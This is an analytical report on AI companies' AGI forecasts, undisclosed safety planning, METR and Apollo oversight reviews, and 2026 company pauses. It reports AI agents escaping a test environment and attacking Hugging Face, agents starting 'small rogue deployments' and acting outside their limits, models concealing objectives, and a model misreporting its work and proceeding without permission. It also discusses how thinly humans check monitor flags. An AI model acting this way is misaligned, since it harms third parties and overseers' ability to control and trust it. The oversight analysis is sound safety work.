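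The dates did not clearly become bolder as the offering approached, although one would expect that if promotion explained them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in early May 2026 Anthropic's Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60 per cent. The June warning, which Clark co-wrote, includes a timeline of AI's role in building Claude that dates the final stage, "closing the loop", only as "20XX?". Lawyers may have preferred the vaguer version, since American rules limit how a company can promote itself while it prepares to sell shares. But in September Amodei again gave a specific timeframe, warning that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway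 AI*.

Vague definitions are better evidence of promotion, though they count against some leaders more than others. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI companies use, declared in September that AGI had arrived. Shultz (2026) points out in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down* that he had said so before. If Huang can announce the same event repeatedly, he has no fixed test for it. Altman also keeps changing the event he forecasts. Amodei, however, has kept the same detailed definition of powerful AI since 2024, and someone choosing words purely for publicity would have avoided so much detail.

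### Alexander's case for sincerity

Scott Alexander's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (15 October 2026) gave the fullest answer to the sceptics. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, so he is not neutral. He offered three arguments against the suspicions that companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful, to distract from present harms, or to get regulators to exclude competitors, all of which he called "clearly false".

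He first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. He also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio turned to activism the same year. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, so running an AI company evidently doesn't make everyone alarmed.

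Alexander also cites people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Alexander thinks Coxon probably lost millions of dollars.

His second argument is that the leaders had the same worries before they had companies to promote. Amodei took part in a recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he wanted AI organisations to cooperate on safety because he feared an arms race. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who presented OpenAI's executives with ideas for avoiding such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president,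 kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

Alexander's third argument is that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb", and two other sources give reasons to agree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, made headlines in September when he wrote, in response to Coxon, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", though he had also said that the risk from current models was low. The State of AI notes that no bank selling a company's shares wants headlines like these. Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, writes that AI companies discourage employees from talking about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried feel they have to resign to speak. He argues that a company using fear as marketing would encourage such talk.

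These arguments make it very hard to believe that Amodei invented his fear of AI to sell shares. Alexander's best critics accept this but question how much it proves.

One reply is that a leader can be sincere and still profit from what he says. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, propose that the leaders may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also be deadly. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile article, grants that most people who warn about AI believe what they say, but calls Anthropic's version "commercially useful". Employees' silence also fits this reading, since a company might let its chief executive speak about danger when doing so helps the company and discourage everyone else from speaking.

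Investors may also select for sincere believers. If fifty founders had honest forecasts spread evenly between 2027 and 2060, and investors preferred those who expected AGI soonest, the founders of the best-funded companies would all have short forecasts, and none of them would have lied. The Contrarian hints at a similar effect when it accepts that there are many true believers but attributes the popularity of their view in the industry partly to corporate convenience. If investors do select founders this way, neither a leader's sincerity nor agreement among leaders makes their forecasts reliable.

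The biggest limitation of Alexander's case is that it addresses the leaders' fear of AI but not their forecast dates. A man who has feared superintelligence since 2013 could still exaggerate how soon it will come. AI researchers in general also seem to share the leaders' worry more than their dates, given the survey median of 2047. Investors would care more about the dates, because a warning that AI might kill everyone at some point this century gives them no reason to buy shares this year.

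Evidence about the dates themselves is thinner but mostly suggests the forecasts are sincere. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shane Legg discussed a forecast he published in 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up. It already centred on 2028, and he has hardly moved the date in fifteen years. In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo publicly changed his forecasts to later dates. Someone who only wanted to advertise short timelines would not have announced that change, though his reputation now rests partly on such forecasts. Altman has no comparable record, and the promotional explanation is most plausible in his case.

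### What Anthropic told investors

Under US law, investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in a share offering document, and the legal protection that normally covers forecasts doesn't apply to an initial public offering. Anthropic published its offering document, an S-1, on 26 October 2026, so outsiders can compare Amodei's essays with what the company was willing to tell investors.

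Anthropic warned in its S-1 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as quoted by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and it acknowledges that this concern exists within the company too. The company also disclosed that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may therefore decline. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

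The length of the risk disclosures in Anthropic's IPO filing proves little about the company's sincerity. Jay Ritter, a finance professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, notes that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Disclosure protects a company from investors who later complain they weren't warned, so a lawyer would probably have advised mentioning extinction even if the executives thought the risk absurd.

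The same caution gives a company reason to leave out dates. In the passages on existential risk that Nolan and Boston 25 News quote, Anthropic describes what AI could do but gives no year. Even a company that firmly expected powerful AI in 2027 would have reason to omit the year, since an investor could sue if it came in 2029. The omission therefore doesn't show that Anthropic doubts Amodei's forecasts, though a sceptic might read it that way.

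Anthropic's account of its business is more informative because the company would have no defensive reason to include it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the core of the business plan is to achieve recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also found that the company has roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power and $131 billion on hand. This plan and these commitments would be an expensive way to promote a forecast Anthropic didn't believe, so they are good evidence that it expects AI to improve quickly. However, the computing power might pay for itself through ordinary sales even if powerful AI didn't arrive until 2032.

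Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. If fear of extinction sold shares, Anthropic would presumably have emphasised it more in the document it used to sell them. The warnings evidently didn't deter investors either, as the shares rose more than 34 per cent on their first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

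The one noticeable difference between the S-1 and what Amodei said elsewhere concerns slowing down. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would not slow down on its own and that, apart from letting in outside evaluators, any steps would have to cover the whole industry. On the day the shares began trading, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic could delay an unsafe model without accepting a permanently slower pace than its rivals. But the promise would be hard to enforce, and a critic would want to know which statement the company bases its plans on.

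### What the critic can still demand

Even if the dates are promotional, discounting them doesn't make AGI unlikely. Suppose a reader gives AGI by 2027 a 10 per cent chance before hearing from any company leader. If the leaders would say "2027" whatever the truth, their forecast is uninformative and the estimate stays at 10 per cent. If they would say it 90 per cent of the time when AGI really is that close and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, the estimate rises to about 14 per cent:

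(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

Both figures meet or nearly exceed Hobbhahn's threshold for needing a plan. Even a company that privately expects AGI in 2035 needs a plan for that year.

The reply that the forecasts are promotional is also awkward for the companies. Anthropic can't defend having no plan by calling its forecast a sales pitch, because it would be admitting that it misled the public, its investors and the White House. In practice, the reply is an accusation from outsiders, such as columnists, and it makes the company's position worse.

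If a forecast is insincere, the critic should ask the company to correct it and disclose what it really expects. Companies presumably have real expectations, since nobody commits $800 billion to computing power without assumptions about what AI will be able to do and when. Legislators could ask for those assumptions under oath. Testimony would be a better test than an essay or an S-1 filing because legislators choose the questions and can insist on a probability and a year. The critic can then ask for a safety plan that fits the dates the company used to set its budget.

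Most cases probably fall between honesty and deceit. Anthropic's leaders look sincere but overconfident. The company arranged most of its dated safety goals around early 2027, which it would have had little reason to do if the forecast were only for show. Critics can keep the original demand and add that the company should publish how its earlier forecasts turned out, so readers can judge how much to trust the next one.

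OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated researcher is a target, although Altman has also called it plausible. When a company presents a target as a forecast, it makes its own decision sound like something that will happen to it. Critics can judge OpenAI more strictly on a target than on an honest forecast, because it can't plead uncertainty about an event it is scheduling. OpenAI can also set dates for the safeguards, and postpone the automated researcher if the safeguards are late.

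The hardest case to judge is a leader who mentions an early date only as a possibility, perhaps to persuade a talented researcher to join. "It could happen by 2027" is true whether the probability is 1 per cent or 30 per cent, but the researcher may hear something closer to a prediction. A critic can ask the leader to state a probability and to give the public the same one he gives recruits. If it is 1 per cent, the company should describe the job to recruits more honestly, and if it is 30 per cent, the company should be able to show them what it will do if AGI arrives by then, before they leave their current jobs.

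## Whether adequate planning exists but is not public

The third reply to the critics is that the companies are preparing for AGI by the dates their leaders forecast but can't show everyone how. Nobody can refute this by reading published documents, because it is a claim about unpublished ones. Outsiders can still test part of it, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have let METR see some of their private material.

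### Reasons for secrecy

A plan for controlling a very capable model would have to describe how the company monitors it and what the monitors tend to miss. A foreign spy would find that useful, and so might the model itself if the document ended up in its training data. Publishing a plan can also reveal trade secrets. To explain why a safeguard has to be ready by spring 2027, a company has to disclose what it expects its models to do by then, which tells competitors that some line of research is working. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish gave a similar reason for redacting METR's November assessment.

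Legal risk gives companies another reason to be cautious about what they publish. Investors can sue over a misleading statement, and California can fine a company that violates its own published framework, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less in public. Companies could also argue that their plans change so quickly that a public version would be out of date by the time lawyers approved it.

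This last argument is weak, because Anthropic already publishes dated goals and revises them in public. The others are good reasons to withhold parts of a plan, but they don't explain saying nothing about it. A company would not help spies by announcing that it has a plan for 2027 and 2028, that its board has approved it and that three named experts have read it. Google DeepMind told the Guardian about its unreported safety work, but didn't say whether that work adds up to a plan or whether anyone outside the company has checked it.

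### What company staff have said

The best evidence of private planning is the existence of an unredacted version of Anthropic's roadmap, which shows that at least one company has set goals with dates and withheld parts of them from the public. Rohin Shah's remark that it would be misleading to say Google DeepMind has no plan also suggests private planning.

Other staff have said openly what is missing. The clearest example is Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Pistillo and colleagues collect several other examples. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". The same month, OpenAI wrote that it doesn't yet know "how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

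A company can have a plan without having a solution. For example, it might fund three lines of research, set a date for deciding which is working, and stop training larger models if none is. Neither Hubinger nor Pachocki ruled out such a plan, but their statements make it very hard to believe that the companies have privately solved the problem.

Anthropic also appears to have left some basic decisions open as late as November 2026. Pistillo and colleagues report that, in an amended share-offering document filed on 2 November, the company said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as AI agents take on more research. It hadn't specified which decisions. A company that had settled the matter would probably not say it was still considering it, though Anthropic might have a list that it prefers not to publish. According to its roadmap, AI could plausibly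 be automating research within a few months of that filing.

### METR's review of the February risk report

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report offers the most direct test, because it covered the automation of research and METR could compare the published argument with private evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the argument and the evidence in detail.

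Anthropic claimed a very low risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It treated AI research, the field it knows best, as an early indicator for the rest. Opus 4.6 wasn't close to fully automating AI research, so Anthropic considered the risk from automated research low for the time being. Because the model had already reached the top of most of the relevant automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher.

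METR began its official review on 6 March. Anthropic gave METR a supplementary document containing an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for faster progress, the survey questions and details of how Anthropic followed up with respondents. From an earlier review, METR also had a version of a report with five passages the public couldn't see, and Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. In correspondence, Anthropic added examples of mistakes the model makes and data on how staff used it.

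Anthropic couldn't have concluded from the survey that the risk was very low, even if all 16 people had given the lowest answer to the most important question. That question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent, so someone who put the chance at 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who put it at one in a thousand.

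Five of the 16 first gave a different answer. Anthropic messaged them directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It added that people may feel more pressure to play down a risk in a conversation than in a survey, and that Anthropic had followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk.

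The wording may also have influenced the answers. Staff read in the survey's first line that it was a main input on "ruling out or in" Anthropic's ASL-4 threshold for AI research, and the crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their work, because of its own earlier experiment with programmers. This objection doesn't clearly favour either side, since the programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them, and staff who made the same mistake would have made Opus 4.6 look more capable than it was.

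METR also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had argued only that full automation of AI research was some way off, but AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it. If agents did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that AI would automate AI research before it automated more directly dangerous work, such as research on biological weapons.

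METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. The private correspondence helped somewhat, but METR also needed evidence from outside the company. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of any credible report, after months of use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. With only the original risk report, METR would probably have rejected that conclusion.

On 27 April METR sent Anthropic two versions of its review. The original assessed the risk report as it stood, and the updated version took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. In the original, METR criticised Anthropic for writing that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one had never directly answered the question. METR also criticised it for leaving out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements in the survey. The updated version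 drops these two complaints but keeps the verdict that the evidence was inadequate. METR recommends the original version to readers.

METR was well placed to find a strong private argument behind Anthropic's weak public one, if there was one. It found useful material, but not enough. But this is a single case, and it concerned the danger from an existing model, whereas a plan concerns models the company hasn't built yet. METR also saw only what Anthropic chose to share. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, and it deserves some credit for letting METR publish without redactions.

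### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published a broader assessment, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This pilot assessed the risk from misaligned agents that companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement, the companies let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine private evidence about how the companies control their agents. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its private evidence METR might publish, but had no editorial control.

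METR examined whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm inside a company. METR, as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, concluded that the agents plausibly had all three to start "small rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control. That counts against the idea that the companies' private safeguards were much better than their public documents suggested. It doesn't mean that the agents could have sustained a large operation, and it describes the situation in early 2026. Both the agents and the safeguards will have changed since then.

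METR wrote that, except where its report notes otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Four competitors therefore let an outsider publish a frank assessment of how well they control their own agents. Anthropic, however, heavily redacted the November assessment of how fast its research was going and why. Companies apparently find it much easier to be open about their safeguards than about what is speeding up their research. A safety plan includes both kinds of information, but companies could probably publish the part about safeguards.

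None of this work was designed to find or grade a long-term plan. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes the aim as assessing near-term risk from losing control of AI, using capability tests, evidence of real-world effects, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. If two companies had equally good models and safeguards in 2026, METR could reasonably give them the same assessment even if one had an excellent plan for 2028 and the other had none.

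The November assessment came closer to the subject of planning, but METR's attempt to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety was dropped partway through, as Pistillo and colleagues note. That check would have been very informative, because a company that really expects AI to take over its research within months should already be moving resources to match. According to METR's account, quoted by thezvi, interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant data in a few cases. METR submitted about 100 pages before the redactions. It accepts that the public now has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports.

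Private documents can also make a company look less ready. METR found, for example, that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, so the information Anthropic had kept private was a reason to hurry.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

A private plan needs people to write and update it. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team's job was to assess whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and to design ways of containing them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The reported disbanding came weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

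OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, later admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times hasn't withdrawn its report. Nobody denies that senior staff within existing teams now look after the separate risks, so the dispute is mostly about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

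Constantin worried that no single team now had an overview of the risks. Jain presumably has one, but one executive may not be able to replace a team whose main job was to think about how the risks fit together. Planning for an automated researcher would need that kind of thinking, since the same model could be a security problem, an alignment problem and a reason to postpone a training run.

The change might have helped by putting a senior person on AI that improves itself, the problem the critics care about most. Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team after arriving from Anthropic in February, is staying at OpenAI to concentrate on it, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. OpenAI's framework left the safeguards for fully automated research undefined when it was published.

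Turnover is a more serious concern. Adnkronos lists Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as earlier groups that OpenAI had dissolved. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times, that the safety leader Johannes Heidecke, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the ethics chief Chloe Bakalar had all recently left. A company can keep a plan through such changes if it is properly written down, but each departure takes some of the plan away if much of it exists only in the heads of the people who made it. Outsiders can't tell which is true of OpenAI.

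### Apollo's proposed reporting standard

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research noted that there was no public evidence on whether companies might run their most advanced systems internally with little scrutiny. By November 2026 there was some evidence, but it was patchy. Pistillo and colleagues, also at Apollo, found that the companies report voluntarily and sporadically on how much AI research they have handed over to AI agents, and that each uses its own measures. For example, Anthropic publishes the share of its work at each level of automation, while OpenAI publishes how often agents succeed at each type of task. A reader can't tell from these figures which company has handed over more.

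The available figures suggest that people check very little of what the agents do. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people read at most one in a million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions went to a person for review. These rates would be acceptable if the monitors caught nearly everything serious, but Apollo found no published test of the human reviewers who are supposed to catch what the monitors miss.

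Apollo wants the American government's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a minimum reporting standard. It proposes the following measures as a start:

| What officials would learn | What a company would report |
|---|---|
| Whether anyone catches serious problems | The share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss |
| How quickly people respond | The time from an agent's action to a flag, then to a human review, then to a fix |
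| How independently agents work | The automation level of each type of task, marking any line of research in which AI leads every task |
| What agents could do on their own | The computing power they can spend without approval, and their access to training runs and tests |
| Which decisions stay with people | A list of decisions that agents may not make |
| Whether human approval means anything | The share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that people reject |
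| Whether the limits hold | A description of each case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people |

Planting flaws to test whether people find them is an old idea. American authorities project images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray screens of airport security staff, and examiners test clinical laboratories with samples whose results the examiners already know. Apollo notes that such tests probably make detection look better than it is, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

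An incident at OpenAI in September illustrates the second measure. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and they still read 50 a week, they would need 100 weeks to read them all. The company would presumably assign more reviewers, as Apollo acknowledges, but nobody knows whether that would be enough.

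The test of human approval is a response to a trial in which people chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option their AI agent was secretly favouring. Some people might have chosen it anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much the agents changed people's minds. But it suggests that a person's signature on an agent's proposal isn't strong evidence that the person made the decision.

Apollo has tested monitors for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and a standard like this would create more demand for such work. The proposal is still good, mainly because it relies on results that would be hard to fake with a well-written document. It wouldn't reveal a plan, though, because nearly all the measures describe the present. Only the list of reserved decisions commits a company to anything in the future. Officials could at least see whether agents were gaining independence faster than people were getting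 better at checking them and, if so, ask what the company intended to do about it.

### Between secrecy and full publication

A company that can't publish its whole plan can publish most of it, as Anthropic has done with its roadmap. Redaction works best when an independent reader can compare the redacted and unredacted versions, because otherwise outsiders can't tell whether a redaction covers a trade secret or an embarrassing admission. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on both redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR (2026) later saw an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

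Confidential expert review would suit a plan well if the experts, the second of the three audiences Hobbhahn described, could tell the public whether the plan was credible without repeating the details. They could also check a year later whether the company had followed it. METR's experience suggests that a company needs to be able to redact dangerous or commercially sensitive details, but that a veto over the whole review could keep a bad verdict from ever appearing. METR therefore wants to limit future agreements to redaction.

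Someone also has to request an outside review. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request one for the August risk report but hadn't used it. METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. Reviewers can judge only the risks a report covers, so a plan for 2028 would need a separate review.

Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company for a long period, in September 2026. They could learn more than reviewers, who mostly read what the company sends, because they can ask for a document that came up in a meeting. An embedded evaluator might have spoken to the five employees whose survey answers Anthropic queried, while METR had to rely on summaries. The evaluator could also notice if nobody is following a written plan.

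It is unclear whether any embedded evaluators have started. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish said that METR's November assessment was separate from them, so it does not fulfil Anthropic's pledge. Later that month Pistillo and colleagues wrote only that companies and governments had "expressed interest" in such arrangements. Embedded evaluators would be little help on this question if their terms barred them from discussing long-term plans or from telling the public that there aren't any.

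Governments are another possible audience. Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies give selected staff and relevant agencies an account of a system's capabilities, test results and safeguards before using it internally, and that they work out emergency procedures with governments. They suggested that governments could offer better security and access to energy in return. Sharing this information with an agency would avoid most of the trade-secret problem, since the agency doesn't compete with the company, but spies could then try to steal it from the agency as well.

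The law already requires some disclosure. Pistillo and colleagues list the safety frameworks or protocols and the transparency reports required under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI have committed to giving the EU's AI Office safety and security reports on their models. These reports go to a regulator, so a company can include more in them than it would publish.

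These duties mostly concern policies and particular models. According to Pistillo and colleagues, existing and proposed rules mostly don't require companies to disclose specific information about handing research over to AI, or to let government assessors or embedded evaluators examine how they do it. California may change this. In November, its Government Operations Agency recommended mandatory reporting of information similar to the automation levels Anthropic publishes voluntarily. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require safety frameworks nationally.

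None of the duties Apollo describes requires a plan tied to a company's own forecast. The second draft of the European code came closest, because it called for best-effort estimates of when risks would arise. Such estimates would show a regulator the company's dates, but the company wouldn't have to explain what will be ready by then. A legislature could require that explanation, using the dates in the company's own budget, and let companies file it confidentially.

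## What the companies did as the forecast capabilities drew near

A company's conduct can also show how well it has prepared, and outsiders can observe some of it even when the company's plans are private. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents at all the leading companies acted outside their developers' limits during 2026, sometimes reaching other organisations' computer systems. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, each company had to decide how far to slow down, with or without useful guidance from its earlier documents.

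### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI was still using its April 2025 framework, under which a model at the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release and a model at the Critical threshold also needs them during development (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025).

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that GPT-6 Astra, which it hadn't yet released, might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI responded by applying its strictest controls to Astra, including stronger isolation and tighter limits on network access. Some training and testing already met the new standard and went ahead, but a significant number of jobs stopped until staff could move them to upgraded systems. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra that involved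 tools. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model was Critical. It began releasing the model two days later, less than four weeks after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cybersecurity capabilities.

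It is debatable whether this satisfied the framework. OpenAI acted on a suspicion without waiting for a formal finding, as it had said it would. But it had also promised to halt all further development until it had specified Critical safeguards, and it stopped only the work that fell short of the new controls. It kept that promise if the August controls were those safeguards, because the work that continued met them, but broke it if they were a stopgap. Either way, OpenAI was writing the standard as the model arrived, although the framework called for significant progress on Critical safeguards by the time a model reached High.

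Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI realised because of the July incident that its safety assumptions had been too weak, and would rewrite the framework. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers would be unable to proceed with their work until the new requirements were met.

OpenAI had published a newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026, written with Californian and European law in mind. It would have helped little, because it mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round its overseers.

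### OpenAI's two pauses and a cancelled release

In August OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research systems and to look for weaknesses by attacking them itself, Help Net Security reports. The wider security work caused significant costs and delays, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the activity it covered.

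Despite these repairs, an agent in training again acted outside its permitted limits on 20 September, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on an OpenAI post of 18 November, so it had probably ended by early October.

The August pause was partly a response to Astra's capabilities, which the framework covers. The September pause responded to something an agent had done, which the framework has no rule for. By pausing in September, OpenAI did more than it had promised, but it had published no conditions for starting again.

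At the end of September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said was a separate case from the models whose training it had paused. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

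Under the framework, OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it reliably follows instructions. Jain's results would weaken that argument, but the framework doesn't give a score below which OpenAI would refuse to release a model.

Altman told CNBC that the cancellation was in the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was citing it as an example of how the company slows down for safety. Both descriptions may be true, but withholding a bad product doesn't take much restraint. OpenAI also gave up fairly little, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train further models from the same base.

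### Anthropic's pause and its later delay

In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic promises a delay in only two situations, both of which depend on how far its competitors have got. In August the company paused some work anyway. According to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

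Anthropic went further in the autumn. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had taken first steps towards voluntarily following the rules he wanted Congress to pass. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that reproduces his announcement of the essay, gives the details. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. It had also imposed a 14-day bar on using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except on safety. Parekh (2026) also reports the 14-day rule in the newsletter *AI*.

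The policy almost certainly didn't require the delay in pretraining. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed in November that it might soon meet the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Once the definition is met, the policy calls for a delay if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. But Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By Mowshowitz's reading of the share-offering document, Anthropic had told investors a month earlier that it wouldn't slow down on its own.

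The delay fits Anthropic's roadmap better than it fits the company's policy. The roadmap's goals on investigating attacks and monitoring AI development are due on 1 January, so Anthropic could meet both before pretraining begins. Its security hardening, however, isn't due until July. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January, which leaves the company to judge its own readiness.

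The 14-day rule is also much weaker than the law Amodei wants. He is asking Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

### Google DeepMind's quieter record

Senior staff at Google DeepMind supported slowing AI development in principle. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that became necessary. The signatories included Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Fortune, 2026). The blogger Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that in September Demis Hassabis also backed Amodei's call to slow down. Mowshowitz reports that Google plans to set up a safety standards body with OpenAI and Anthropic by early 2027.

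No comparable pause at Google DeepMind has come to light, although one of the incidents that Pistillo and colleagues list involved its Gemini models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Outsiders can't tell from the release dates whether any Gemini 4 model was capable enough to need a safety case under Google DeepMind's framework, or whether the company followed its rule. It may have had less need to stop than its rivals because it was better prepared, or it may have continued without being better prepared.

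| Case | What the company's document had required | What the company did | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, August to September | Safeguards during development at Critical; a halt if OpenAI hadn't specified them | Stopped work that fell short of new controls, continued the rest, then released the model with limits | Partly |
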